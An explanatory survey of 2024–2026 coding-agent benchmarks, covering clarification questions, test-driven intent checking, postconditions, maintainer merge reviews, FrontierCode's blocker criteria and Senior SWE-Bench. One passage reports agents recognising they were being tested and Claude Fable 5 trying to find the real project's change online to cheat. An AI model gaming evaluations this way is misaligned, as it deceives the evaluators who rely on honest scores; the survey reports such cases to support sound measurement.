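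ChatGPT asked questions about 32% of the incomplete prompts but only 6% of the inconsistent ones. It still solved 53% of the inconsistent prompts, compared with 28% of the incomplete ones, presumably because it could often ignore a wrong example and follow the text.

The researchers also built an agent called Okanagan that checks the task and ChatGPT's first program for things to ask about. It asked questions on 73% of the altered tasks and raised ChatGPT's pass@1 from 31.3% to 39.6%. On the original HumanEval, it scored 27.5%, compared with 65.6% for ChatGPT, because it asked unnecessary questions and the grading required code in the first reply. Developers have a reason to train models not to ask questions when a benchmark counts every question as a failure.

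Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in *Ambig-SWE* on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-4o to shorten each issue, keeping the general problem but removing the details needed to solve it. They then gave models a mixture of full and shortened issues and let them ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt said that success depended on having all the details, that share fell to 18%, and Sonnet 4 asked unnecessary questions about 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any instruction, although it solved ordinary SWE-bench tasks about as well as Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished full issues from shortened ones no better than chance.

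In a separate experiment, the models had to ask for missing details, and GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue. All six models resolved significantly more tasks than they did from the shortened issues alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full issues, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

The most useful questions were about things that only the user knew. One Astropy issue had been shortened to say that a method failed with a certain kind of input. Sonnet 4 asked which method and got the name `Header.fromstring`. On another issue, Llama asked about "known workarounds" and got no new information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models usually searched the project first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

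The experiment probably overstates how much real users' answers would help. The simulated user also had the developers' discussion of the issue and the names of the files to change. GPT-4o's shortened issues left more for the answers to restore than most naturally vague issues do, since those more often include error messages and pieces of code.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but agents in use in 2026 still rarely asked for clarification, doing so in about 3% of turns in the *SWE-chat* sessions. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) makes asking part of the task by giving agents a short opening request and letting them message a simulated user at any point.

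An agent can also fill some gaps without a user. Lin and colleagues took 116 SWE-bench Lite tasks that an agent had failed and gave it one question and answer about each project. A model that had seen the hidden tests chose the question, and another answered it from the files that the reference solution changes. The agent then solved 26 tasks. Roughly 71% of the questions were about how the existing code worked, which an agent could in principle learn by reading it.

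### Scoring clarification, planning and code separately

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate misunderstood requests from poor plans and bad code on 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. Each task has a plan for making the change and a list of requirements, 4.5 on average, that the issue doesn't spell out. GPT-5.4 drafted both from the issue, the project and the merged pull request, and two of the researchers checked them.

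One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. When it imported a table in TSV format (columns separated by tabs), it removed spaces from the start and end of cells even if the user had switched that off. The list also includes a requirement that the fix not change how the program imports CSV files, which use commas. A careful programmer could infer this requirement, because the issue concerns only TSV.

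Three agents, each tested with six models, resolved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, read the record of each failed run and labeled the first stage at which it went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement. Planning errors accounted for 5.5% to 17.8% and coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4%. People agreed with the judge's label in 46 of 50 cases.

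This counting rule increases the share of missed requirements, because a run that misunderstood the issue and also contained a coding error counts only as a misunderstanding. Missed requirements would probably still be a large category under other rules. The list of requirements also comes partly from the merged fix, so it may include choices that nobody could have inferred beforehand. When an agent misses one of those, the run is counted as the agent's failure even though the prompt was underspecified.

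Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's record. Claude Code's records covered 64.5% of the points about how to make the change, while OpenCode's covered only 31.1%. Yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks, 33.0% against Claude Code's 32.8%. The measure evidently depends on how much an agent writes down, which is a poor indicator of how well it understands the task.

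Kimi K3, the best model on these tasks, resolved 46.6% on average. It solved 97.5% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where engineers had made sure the instructions covered everything the tests checked. The gap is so large that fuller instructions probably explain much of it, but they can't explain all of it, because the projects and tests also differ and Kimi K3 may have seen the older SWE-Bench Pro fixes in training. Agents in SWE-RPG can't ask users questions, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of the missed requirements a short conversation would have recovered.

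### Letting users confirm tests

People often find it easier to judge an example than to write a complete description. TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, uses this to find out what the user means before it shows any code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an MBPP task to recognise "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which leaves unclear whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. The reference solution allows only two sequences, so it accepts `aa_bb` and rejects `aa_bb_cc`.

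TiCoder has a model write several programs and several tests, and runs every test on every program. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, using this score:

score = smaller group / larger group

where one group passes the test and the other fails it. With ten programs, a five-five split scores 1 and a nine-one split scores 1/9. An even split is best because TiCoder can then discard half the programs whichever way the user answers. Here it might ask whether the function should return true for `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says no, TiCoder drops every program that returns true. The user can also say that the case is undefined, and then it drops nothing.

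*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that one question was enough to produce a test that the user accepted for 61% of MBPP tasks and 73% of HumanEval tasks. In these experiments, the reference solution stood in for the user. The accepted tests can stay with the program and catch later mistakes.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tried TiCoder with 15 programmers, who each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. The plain assistant showed five programs, only one of them correct, and participants picked it 40% of the time. With TiCoder, they first judged two proposed tests, and their success rate rose to 84%. They also reported less mental effort. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer programs to choose from, since TiCoder usually left three or four.

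With a third assistant, participants typed the expected result themselves. Their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than with the plain assistant. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. An error like this makes TiCoder discard the only correct program.

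The participants worked from descriptions that the researchers had written, so the study shows that tests help people apply a requirement they already have, but not how well tests help people discover what they want. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit larger projects, where a test can need so much set-up code that a user can't easily judge the test.

### Postconditions and what they miss

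A test checks one input. A *postcondition* is a rule about a function's input and output that must hold every time the function finishes. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, explain the idea with a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of the 2, or removing both copies and leaving 1, 3, 4. Suppose the user wants the second. This postcondition expresses part of that:

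```
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

It requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. That rules out the first reading, but an empty result also passes, because it contains no number that could break the rule. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, adds a second line:

```
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

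Now every number that occurs once in the original list must also appear in the result. The two lines together still miss some errors:

| Result for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | First line only | Both lines | What the user wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects | no |
| empty list | accepts | rejects | no |
| 4, 3, 1 | accepts | accepts | no, if the order matters |
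| 1, 1, 3, 4 | accepts | accepts | no |

The last result passes because the rules count how often 1 occurs in the original list, not in the result. A stricter rule would close both gaps:

```
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

But the right-hand side is a complete solution to the task. If a model writes both the program and this rule, it can make the same mistake in each.

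Endres and colleagues found a similar trade-off when GPT-4 wrote postconditions for HumanEval from the docstrings alone. When they asked for postconditions covering the whole function, 63% were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of a set of wrong programs on average. When they asked for simpler postconditions, 77% were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52% on average. Many of the simpler ones checked little more than the result's type, such as whether it was a whole number.

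A rule counts as correct here if the reference solution satisfies it on every test. If the reference solution doesn't do what the user wanted, a rule can be correct by this measure and still be wrong. Lahiri argues that only the user can settle what was wanted, and that tools should therefore ask about the cases where a request is most likely to be ambiguous.

Experts can also overlook gaps in a rule. Lahiri describes a rule for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version requires every shared element to be present, but it doesn't specify order, so it would still accept ChatGPT's unsorted answer 8, 1, 6 to HumanEval's `common` task.

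Incomplete rules can still be useful. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions for functions with known bugs in real Java projects, and these rules caught 64 of the 525 bugs studied. In one case, a function lost precision when it reversed the direction of a line. Without seeing the bug report, GPT-4 wrote a rule that the new direction must be the exact opposite of the old one, and the faulty code violated it.

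### What developers choose

Researchers can also learn what users want by letting them compare answers to their own requests. *Copilot Arena* (2025) had developers choose between two models' suggestions in a code editor as they worked. It collected more than 11,000 choices among ten models, and the resulting ranking differed from those of existing benchmarks. The paper attributes the difference to a more realistic mix of code and tasks. Preferences were similar across programming languages but varied considerably with the kind of task, so one overall ranking may be wrong for a particular developer.

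These choices reflect the developer's own intent, which no benchmark's hidden tests can do. But a developer who picks a suggestion while working may not have run it, and could prefer code that looks tidy but contains a bug. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collected 14,000 conversations in five months, lets people run the programs before they choose. Users still notice only the errors they trigger, and nobody can repeat the comparison exactly with a new model, because the original users aren't there to judge its answers.

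### The case for fixed, full prompts

A fixed prompt gives every system the same information, so score differences can't come from one system receiving a clearer request. With a simulated user, they could also come from the questions each system happened to ask and the answers it got. A full prompt also makes the tests fairer, because a grader can reasonably require what the prompt states. Short prompts, such as those in FrontierCode, need graders that accept several reasonable readings.

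There is also no single realistic style of prompt to copy. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. Only a third had three or more user messages, so a single request is less artificial than it may seem. In the longer sessions, people switched between asking questions, planning, reviewing and changing code. Samples of long sessions from three public collections showed markedly different patterns. Slinko and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should name the users it is meant to represent and match their habits.

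Fixed prompts are therefore good for comparing systems, but the scores measure performance on requests that somebody has already made clear. The best remedy so far is to keep the full prompt and report a second score for a realistic version of the same task, as Kim and colleagues did. BigCodeBench does something similar for single functions with its two prompt styles. The gap between the two scores estimates how much a system depends on the extra detail, if the shorter prompt still contains enough information for the tests to be fair.

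## Grading patches as maintainers would, 2026

Maintainers who review a pull request read the code as well as running the tests. They may send it back because it duplicates a function the project already has, edits files unrelated to the issue, or comes without a test of its own. A patch's *mergeability* is whether they would accept it into the code base. SWE-bench's hidden tests can't measure most of what maintainers check, so in 2026 researchers began to grade patches by maintainers' decisions, or by written criteria meant to reproduce those decisions.

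### What four maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 31 that had failed, and 47 of the original human patches. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood at the time of the issue, and either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR asked them not to object to missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

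The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR treated that rate as the best result such a review could give and divided the models' results by it. The five models had passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts.

| | Five models, average | Human patches | Models relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 56% | 100% | 56% |
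| Maintainers would merge it | 21% | 68% | 31% |

The gap in the last column is about 25 percentage points (24.2 by METR's own calculation). Without the adjustment, it is 34.9. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 18 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 80%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. A maintainer might recognise a patch that the project had merged, and human contributors could revise their work after comments, while each agent had one attempt.

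Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false positives of the grader, like the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found by comparing behaviour. Rejections for poor code aren't evidence against the tests, which weren't meant to measure style.

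The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without, in the maintainers' view, solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches now passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

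Small complaints about style don't explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By that standard, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

METR is less sure that the gap is growing, and five models are too few to settle the question. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that held the record when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate seemed to rise faster than the test score.

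METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems. All the patches came from one harness, the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model tested is now more than a year old.

### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

METR's main results assume that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. METR checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. Maintainers found an acceptable patch for only one issue (3.7%). A month earlier, OpenAI's audit had faulted 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

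The two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, among the 138 that its model o3 kept failing. METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would merge. If an agent writes a bad patch for a task with unfair tests, the task adds to OpenAI's count but the patch doesn't add to METR's. A correct but badly written patch wouldn't add to METR's count either. METR's three projects also don't include Pylint or SymPy, the source of two of OpenAI's clearest examples.

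The sample is also tiny, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR's result is a good reason to think that most failing patches from these models deserved to fail, but it is only weak evidence against OpenAI's finding about the tasks.

### FrontierCode's written criteria

Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead had them write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' own developers prepared the tasks. Each took over 40 hours to prepare, at least eight times as long as a ClassEval class.

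Task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and come with the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

Each task has a list of criteria, and the developer marks each one as a *blocker* or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would stop a merge. They include wrong behaviour, but can also cover speed or changes to the wrong files. Non-blockers cover matters such as readability, which a maintainer might mention but let pass. The scoring rule is:

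score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise the weighted share of all criteria that it meets

Suppose the school's grading software were one of these projects. A patch that fixed the median but used poor variable names might score 85%, while one that fixed it with good names but also rewrote the login page would probably score 0.

Ordinary tests and commands check much of this, and a language model compares the patch with written descriptions of good code. Lu and colleagues added three kinds of check.

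One check runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that the median of 1, 3, 5 is 3 would pass on the faulty program B, so it couldn't have caught the bug. A test with 1, 3, 5, 7 would fail, as it should. But the check can't establish that a test is good, because a test that always fails would also satisfy it, as would one that calls a function the old code doesn't have. The grader must also confirm that the test passes on the new code and checks the right behaviour.

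Another check limits the scope of the patch. It can restrict which files the agent edits or how many lines it changes, or use a language model to judge whether a change stays inside a particular function. This addresses a real fault, since Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches more often did too much than too little. But Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human fixes were often longer than the models' because they also improved the surrounding code. A strict limit would count some of that work as a fault, so the check's usefulness depends heavily on the developer who sets the limit.

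The last adapts the tests to the submission. The tool mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the program, so that names and wording match. On the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, such a tool could replace `get_annotation` with `read_type_hint` in the test file, and a correct patch would no longer fail at the import. But the language model might change too much. If it edited the expected answer as well as the name, a wrong patch would pass.

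To find weak criteria, each developer tried to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader rejected it. Devin also looked for loopholes. The developer also had to write four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores were spread between 0 and 100%. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task and solved a random sample themselves.

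Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, which they describe in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks have. The benchmark's careful preparation is better evidence of its quality than this figure.

The first scores were low. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (called Diamond). On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 37% on the full set and 3.8% on Diamond. Each figure is an average of five runs at whichever reasoning setting gave the best result, which slightly inflates every model's score.

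Claude Fable 5 soon more than doubled the record. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8, a figure that matches the Diamond set. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led the other models even at its medium setting.

### A patch that works but fails

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to write one function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle them all. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++), the channel programs use for messages rather than results.

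Some warnings run over several lines. Here are the two ways of handling them, with an invented message:

```
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Keep a copy of the original file.\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Keep a copy of the original file.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second, possibly because calling `LOG_WARNING` separately for each line would have repeated the prefix. The criterion is a blocker, so these patches scored 0.

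Lu and colleagues object that the second version assumes `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` will always write to the same place. If the maintainers later send warnings to a file, the first version lets them move the whole message by changing one function. With the second, only the first line would go to the file. The rest would still appear on the screen, and somebody would have to find every such case by hand.

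So the rejected version is worse for a reason that doesn't depend on taste. The new function is meant to handle warnings in one place, and half of this warning is still outside it. The task description also supports the maintainer, since it asks the agent to encapsulate "all warning logs". But another sentence asks for the function wherever the program prints "warning:" followed by a message, which an agent could take to mean only the line with the prefix.

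The patch doesn't necessarily deserve the same score as one that fails to compile. A maintainer would probably leave a one-line comment, and the agent could make the change in a minute. The blocker accurately records that the maintainer wouldn't merge the patch as it stands, but the zero doesn't show how little work remained. A ClassEval skeleton would have settled the matter beforehand by showing an example, but it would have tested less of the agent's judgment.

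### FrontierCode 2.0

By September the leading models scored just over 50% on FrontierCode 1.1, a revision of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised benchmark allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

Cognition released a harder version on 27 October. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and work on speed. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution edits 67% more files and 89% more lines, and there are 43% more blockers.

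Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent should infer from the code. For instance, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program, and the agent has to fix the same bug in a similar part too. Handling lower-case missing values in the Astropy task was one such requirement.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall in points |
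|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Less than 11 points separated first from last on version 1.1. On version 2.0 the gap is nearly 28 points, and half of it is between second-place GPT-6 Astra and third-place Grok 4.7.

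Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that a patch that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, so a model's score can be lower than the share of tasks it completed. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, which means that between 46% and 65% of its patches could have been mergeable. The range for GPT-6 Astra is 43% to 61%. Because these ranges overlap, the order of the top two could be different if only merges counted.

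The standard is also higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers had found overlooked cases in many of the original changes, and an automated check found a security hole in one, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The corrections make the tasks sounder, but some of the merged human patches might now fail. Scoring those patches by the same criteria, as METR did with its 47 human patches, would show how far 45.5% is from a competent contributor's score.

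### Working code and tasteful code

Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks from the company Snorkel AI, reports two results for each model. The *basic* solve rate is the share of tasks for which the model's patch passes behavioural tests. The *tasteful* solve rate is the share for which the patch also passes a quality review by a language model, whose criteria include avoiding unnecessary code and following the project's practices.

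The two rates ranked models in different orders in early July 2026, when Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these scores:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working patches judged tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

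GPT-5.5 ranked first by ten points when grading covered only behaviour, but last when it also covered quality. METR's maintainers had also found GPT-5's code lower in quality than the Claude models' code, so the pattern had some support from human reviewers.

Three weeks later, much of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had gone. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a tasteful rate of 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 30.5% for Opus 4.8. The number of scored tasks had risen from 88 to 95, but if all the old tasks were still included, the seven new ones could explain at most half of GPT-5.5's 14 additional successes. Snorkel had also replaced its single judge with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the panel lowered scores on average. The rest of the increase must come from chance, from different settings, or from the panel rating GPT-5.5's code higher than the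 first judge did. Such changes can evidently remove much of a nine-point gap between two models on this benchmark.

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in the new results, with 33 tasteful solutions each (34.7%). All three produced a tasteful solution on only 13 tasks, while at least one did on 55, so the models had different strengths despite their equal scores. Opus 5 clearly led on the basic rate, at 62.1%. About 56% of its working patches were also tasteful, which is close to METR's adjusted merge rate for passing patches, though the models, tasks and judges were all different.

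Snorkel also found that some agents recognised the test. Fable 5 showed signs of this in 49% of the trials Snorkel examined, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. In one trial, Fable 5 identified a task as resembling a change to a real project and looked for a way to read that change online. Snorkel then limited internet access to approved sites and excluded any task on which an agent had successfully cheated from the ranking.

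### The newest models and the coding index

After FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI compared its two models on the benchmark, and Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The comparison does not show whether either model beats GPT-6 Astra's 42.8%.

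Independent results suggest little change in coding overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra level with GPT-6 Astra on the company's Coding Agent Index, and GPT-6.2 Sol three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. The index is an average of three tests with equal weight:

- FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks
- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 tasks
- SWE-Atlas-QnA, with 124 questions about how a project's code works

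Sol's decline came from the questions, where it lost 14 points because it left out important facts more often. Losing 14 points on one of the three tests would lower the average by almost five, so Sol must have gained about five points on the other two combined. An agent can therefore get better at changing code and still drop in the index. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises reading the separate scores as well.

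Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. FrontierCode 2.0 is one of nine tests in that index, which also covers science, factual knowledge and office work, so the lead is weak evidence that the model writes more mergeable code than others.

The coding index has changed its main test of software engineering three times since May. It began with a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, then moved to DeepSWE in June, FrontierCode 1.1 in October and FrontierCode 2.0 in November, so a model's index score from the summer cannot be compared with one from the autumn.

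### Whose taste, and which judge

Maintainers disagree about what to merge, and METR's 68% roughly indicates how much. Its reviewers mostly agreed that the human patches were nearly ready, but often wanted further changes. Under FrontierCode's scoring, a disagreement over one blocker can turn a score of 90% into 0. But because the criteria are the same for every model, a maintainer's unusual preference lowers all the scores and distorts the ranking only if some models share it.

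Measuring this would require two maintainers of the same project to grade the same patches. METR could have done this for scikit-learn, but it split the patches between the two reviewers to cover more of them.

A maintainer's standards may differ from the user's. Someone who needs a program to work by tomorrow cares little about where its warnings might go next year. Whether a maintainer would merge a patch is the right measure for agents that contribute to large shared projects, but a poor one for agents that write single-use scripts.

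Language models add errors when they act as judges. Snorkel tested its judges against human experts before using them, and found that the panel gave more consistent scores to the same patch. Consistent judges can still be wrong, and a judge may favour code from its own maker's models. Snorkel's panel includes one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI partly for this reason. When Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode 2.0, a single OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judges the quality of every patch, including those from other OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5, which is near the top of the ranking, decides whether suspicious attempts involved cheating. Running a second judge on the same patches would show how many grades depend on the choice of judge.

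Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Artificial Analysis also has the 132 tasks and runs each agent on them three times, so Cognition isn't the only source of scores. These runs can confirm that the grader gives similar results, but not that its criteria are fair. Because the projects are public, an agent with internet access may still find the original change, though Cognition's altered reference solutions make copying it less useful.

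Cognition also ranks its own model on its own test. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scores 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. Six weeks later, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth of eight on version 2.0. It beat Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built it, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The gain from Cognition's training therefore held when the tasks changed, which suggests that SWE-2's fall in rank was not due to tuning on the old tasks.

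Tests from other organisations show the same mixture of strength and weakness. SWE-2 was about a point behind GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and 31 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. It seems to do well on moderately hard tasks and much less well on the hardest. These comparisons can't rule out that Cognition trained SWE-2 towards its own idea of good code, which both versions of FrontierCode reward. If Cognition published the tasks that version 2.0 no longer uses, other maintainers could judge whether they share that idea. This would have little downside for Cognition, since it no longer ranks models on those tasks.
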